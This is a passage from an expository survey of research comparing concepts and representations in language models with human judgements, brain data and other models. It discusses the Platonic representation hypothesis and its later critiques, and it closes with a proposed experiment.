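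Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models whose language-modelling losses did not differ significantly but whose brain scores did. When they probed the models for more than 200 kinds of linguistic knowledge, the models with lower brain scores generally did worse, especially on grammar and meaning. The evidence was weakest for GPT-2. Its result fell just short of significance on one set of recordings, and its results were inconsistent on the other, where the procedure had removed less of the brain-related information.

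This supports the idea that loss alone does not determine how human-like a model's representations are. But Merlin and Toneva measured the loss on a chapter of a Harry Potter novel or on eleven short stories, and a difference too small to detect in so little text could still matter over trillions of tokens. Brain responses also depend on grammar and meaning, so removing whatever predicts them probably removes general linguistic information. In ordinary pretraining, a model that lost this information would probably be worse at predicting a wider range of text, and training would push the model to relearn it.

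## Concepts compared between models and people, and between one model and another

Reading times and brain recordings reveal little about which things people group together. Psychologists have more direct methods, which researchers now also use on language models. Researchers also compare models with one another, because the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that different learners should group things similarly.

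### How to compare two groupings

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least well. Given "olive oil", "motor oil" and "butter", most people would probably pick motor oil, because it isn't food. A model that grouped phrases by the words in them would pick butter. With enough of these choices, a researcher can represent the items as points in space, placing those that people tend to keep together close to each other.

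Researchers can also get distances from ratings or from a model's internal activity. Here are some invented distances for the same three items.

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Olive oil and butter | 2 | 6 |
| Olive oil and motor oil | 7 | 2 |
| Motor oil and butter | 9 | 8 |

Each column lists the distances from a similarity matrix, a grid that gives the distance between every pair of items. Representational similarity analysis compares two such matrices, often by ranking the pairs in each by distance and correlating the ranks. Here the ranks are 1, 2, 3 for the person and 2, 1, 3 for the model, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The method compares only the pattern of distances, so it works even if the person's data and the model's vectors have different units and numbers of dimensions.

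Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest to each item, not on the distances. In this example, olive oil is the nearest neighbour of both butter and motor oil for the person and for the model. The person and the model differ only on olive oil's nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 2/3. Two unrelated groupings of n items, with k neighbours for each item, have an average overlap of k/(n − 1). That is 1/2 here, but only about 0.01 with 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, so an overlap that looks small can still be far above chance.

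### Human categories, but not their typical members

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models represent the same categories and differences in typicality as people do. They used data from three 1970s psychology studies in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories.

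The researchers took each item's vector from more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, and used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups from each model's best layer scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large scored 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, did about as well as many modern models. Broad human categories therefore seem easy to learn from which words occur together, and models that predict text far better match those categories about as closely.

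The match with typicality was much weaker. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. For vectors from the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models trained on next-token prediction. The layers that separated the categories best gave even weaker correlations.

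This shows that one simple measure of closeness doesn't recover typicality, but a model could represent typicality in another form. Researchers found a simple representation of the board in Othello-GPT only when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Shani and colleagues also used only the models' vectors and did not prompt the models about which birds are typical.

They then compared how efficiently people and models group things, using the formula

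L = complexity + β × spread

The complexity is log₂(number of items) minus the average, over all items, of log₂(size of the item's group). The spread is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group. The researchers set β, the weight on the spread, to 1. Eight items in one group have a complexity of 0 bits but usually a large spread. Two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit, and eight groups of one have a complexity of 3 bits and no spread. A low L means the groups are few and tight.

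The models' groups had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep less efficient categories that support flexible reasoning. But k-means is designed to reduce the spread, so its groups have a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The result is therefore weak evidence that next-token training favours compact representations.

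Their analysis of 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B is more useful for judging whether better prediction displaces human concepts. The match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 training steps. It then improved slowly over the next 400,000, while the layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Unlike the fit to reading times, the match did not peak early and decline.

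### Which models make human-like judgements

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models with people to find out which features of a model predict human-like groupings. The human data came from 12,340 people, who made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects. The researchers chose 128 of these objects and asked each model 35,000 questions such as "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?" They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated, scaled and shifted the model's points to fit the human ones as closely as possible. Finally, they measured how much of the variation in the human points the fitted points explained.

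The strongest predictor of how human-like a model was was instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of how to follow instructions. Larger models tended to be more human-like (r = 0.45), as did models trained on more text (r = 0.33). In a regression that included the other features, wider layers and longer context windows made significant separate contributions, but model size and the amount of training text did not. Some of those features usually grow with model size, so the regression doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

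Instruction tuning may also have made models better at answering the questions without changing how they represent lions and banjos. A model trained only to predict text might continue the prompt without answering the question, even if its internal activity groups the objects as people do. Studdiford and colleagues argue that giving people and models similar tasks makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the scores depend on how well a model can do the task. Scores on a test of instruction-following correlated with human-likeness at 0.68.

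More able models were often, but not always, more human-like. Open models with better scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, generally grouped the objects more like people did (r = 0.74). Yet GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on the benchmark, was less human-like than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, a small method that gives each word a fixed vector, did notably well on human-likeness.

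The effect of a model's size on how closely its word ratings match people's may depend on the kind of meaning being rated. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked 20 Mandarin speakers and five models to rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, such as space, time, causality and emotion. The models, in order of estimated size, were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On eight of the ten dimensions, larger models' ratings correlated better with people's. There was no significant trend for emotion or animacy (how alive or able to act something is).

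The developers of the GPT models have not published their sizes, so the order relies on outside estimates, and Hong and colleagues treat it as a rough guide to capability. The five models also differ in training data and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale. The exceptions are still interesting, because people learn about emotion partly from having emotions. On Yudkowsky's narrower position, the largest differences should be in concepts that depend on the workings of whoever uses them. Emotion fits that description, but it isn't obvious that animacy does.

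Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, found no consistent effect of model size. They collected ratings of 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, from 211 students and several models. Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning. They then compared the distances between sentences in the students' ratings with the distances in each model's.

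The study tested the effect of size with three Gemma models of 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. For emotional sentences, the correlation with people fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.31 in the largest. For slang, it was 0.43 in the 27-billion model and 0.69 in the 31-billion one. The three models belong to different generations, so they differ in training as well as size. Models also matched people's average ratings better than the relations between sentences. GPT-4's overall correlation was 0.76 for the average ratings and 0.64 for the relations.

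None of these comparisons shows a steady loss of human-like groupings as models get larger. They also don't test the effect of small improvements in next-token loss, because nearly all the models differ in many other ways, and most had further training after pretraining.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper treats text and photographs as such shadows, and claims that networks trained on either will learn to represent the same underlying world.

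Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The two sets of neighbours overlapped more for language models that predicted text better.

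The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is strong or weak agreement. Under the settings of a later replication, which used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, a score of 0.16 would mean that a picture and its caption share about 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1, so the agreement would be real, but most neighbours would still differ. Longer captions gave more overlap, probably because short ones leave out most of what a picture shows.

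Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can handle all of them.
- **Capacity.** If there is one best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to hold it and to find it in training.
- **Simplicity bias.** Of the internal arrangements that fit the same data, networks favour the simple ones.

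The first two causes depend on the loss, so they could make networks' representations more alike even if the best representation were complicated and strange to us. Simplicity bias is meant to explain why networks that predict equally well would also have similar representations. The paper's claim that this bias grows with network size is doubtful as a general rule, since Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implied a weaker penalty on complexity in wider networks.

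The paper also proves that convergence happens in an idealised world. Suppose one network sees events as pictures and another sees the same events as text, and neither form loses any information. Both learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. In each network, the similarity between two observations, a and b, then approaches

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

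These probabilities are the same for the pictures and the text, so both networks end up with the same similarity matrix. The proof doesn't cover next-token prediction, and real captions lose a lot of information.

In one of the paper's examples, the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people see between the colours. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement, so the world, the text and human perception seem to match in this case.

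### How much of the convergence survives testing

Some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two causes. Longer vectors raise the similarity that unrelated representations show by chance, by an amount roughly proportional to the vector length divided by the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks, as choosing the best layer did in the reading studies.

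To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They used the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − shuffled threshold) / (maximum score − shuffled threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If a model scores 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.10/0.60, or 0.17.

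Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched the vision models better on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

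Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the standards of agreement in a lattice, which orders them by strength. The Platonic claim is at the top, while the neighbour overlap that supports it is near the bottom. Two models must share neighbours if they match completely, but they can also share neighbours without matching in other ways.

Wu and Khosla (October 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 language models on ordinary web text, using a version of representational similarity analysis that can give more weight to nearby pairs. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, 0.31 with neighbourhoods covering 20% of the texts, and about 0.10 with only the closest neighbours, about 0.5% of the texts.

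The two results are compatible. Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement changes as models become more capable, using a neighbour measure that ignores the order of the neighbours, while Wu and Khosla compared broad and fine agreement within the same pairs of models. Two models might both place a sentence about a spaniel near other sentences about dogs but differ in which one is closest. Noise also obscures small differences in distance more easily, which may explain part of the low figure for local agreement.

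Wu and Khosla also changed the text to see what the agreement depends on. Replacing one model's sentences with paraphrases lowered the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Changes like turning "nobody is riding the bicycle" into "a person is riding the bicycle" lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18 on average. But swapping who did what, as in "the president advised the doctor" and "the doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. Much of the agreement on those sentences seems to come from the words they share.

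Even for lists of made-up words, the correlation between models was 0.31. A shared model of reality can't easily explain this, because such lists don't describe anything. The models may be responding to similar spellings, or their similar designs may lead them to process any input in similar ways.

### Similar representations, different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, conclude that models converge in how they encode a problem but not in how they reason about it. They gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

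The models' representations were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models became alike by representing the world correctly, we would expect the reverse. On maths problems, the representations were more alike when most models were right, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a calculation correctly.

These figures need some caution, because CKA is among the measures Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and the groups of hard and easy problems contained only about 200 each. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Even if later layers differ, that could be because they produce output for each model's own list of tokens. The study shows that similar early representations don't guarantee similar later ones, but it is weaker evidence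 about reasoning.

Its comparison with untrained networks is more informative. Networks with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had 0.612. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which vector length hardly affects, was also higher for untrained networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar. Untrained networks probably group texts by crude features such as shared words, so the similarities between trained models may be smaller but more meaningful. In any case, a high similarity score between two trained models doesn't by itself show that they learned the same thing.

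### From agreement among models to agreement with people

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also cites similarities between models and brains as support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if scale pushes models towards an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, then larger and better models should resemble brains more. But brains may not share it, and the LessWrong commenter who rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis expects that they won't share it with very powerful AIs.

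At the levels that researchers have measured, agreement between models constrains the resemblance to people surprisingly little. Suppose the similarity matrices of model A and of people have a correlation of r, and those of models A and B have a correlation of s. The correlation between model B and people must then lie between

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r is 0.6 and s is 0.53, the average that Wu and Khosla found, model B's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.36 to almost 1. If s were 0.9, the range would still be 0.19 to 0.89. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but researchers have to compare each model with people to find its correlation.

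Models may also converge for reasons other than the structure of the world. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. According to Usama and Chang, a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues found that overlap in data and tasks makes models more alike. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI reason like people, and that they choose designs that suit the available hardware.

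Two philosophical critiques question more generally whether similarity between representations shows that they reflect reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data become alike, but finds the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It objects that representations could not converge to the events behind the data, because those events are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may reflect accidental correlations, and recommends studying how networks use their representations in particular tasks.

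The agreement between vision and language models is the best evidence that shared text is not the whole explanation, since some of the vision models never saw a caption. But people took the photographs, chose which to put online and wrote the captions used in the comparison. They also supplied the category labels that some of the vision models learned from. CLIP models, which train on pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, as we would expect if shared human descriptions contribute to the agreement.

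Human concepts in language models may come from the world's structure or from human writing. The difference matters for predicting what happens when models improve, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to find those concepts in today's models. Concepts that the world's structure favours should also appear in systems that learn from sensors or experiments, but those that models use because writers use them might fade as other sources of data become more important.

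An experiment could separate the effects of the world and the writing by varying them independently. Researchers could simulate two worlds of invented creatures, one in which creatures of the same shape behave alike and another in which creatures of the same colour do. For each world they would make two sets of training data: descriptions by a group of writers, the same for both worlds, and automatic sensor recordings that nobody selected or labelled. They would train separate networks on each set, and use untrained networks and shuffled items as baselines.

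If a network trained on descriptions of a world groups its creatures the same way as a network trained on recordings of that world, shared text can't be the reason. The writers' habits are a likely reason if networks trained on descriptions of different worlds group the creatures alike, since the structure of any one world can't explain that. People could then explore one of the worlds without reading any descriptions and do the odd-one-out task on its creatures. If their choices matched those of a network trained only on recordings, that would show that human-like groupings can arise without human text. Repeating the test with several network designs would help show whether the match depends on a bias shared by people and only one kind of network.
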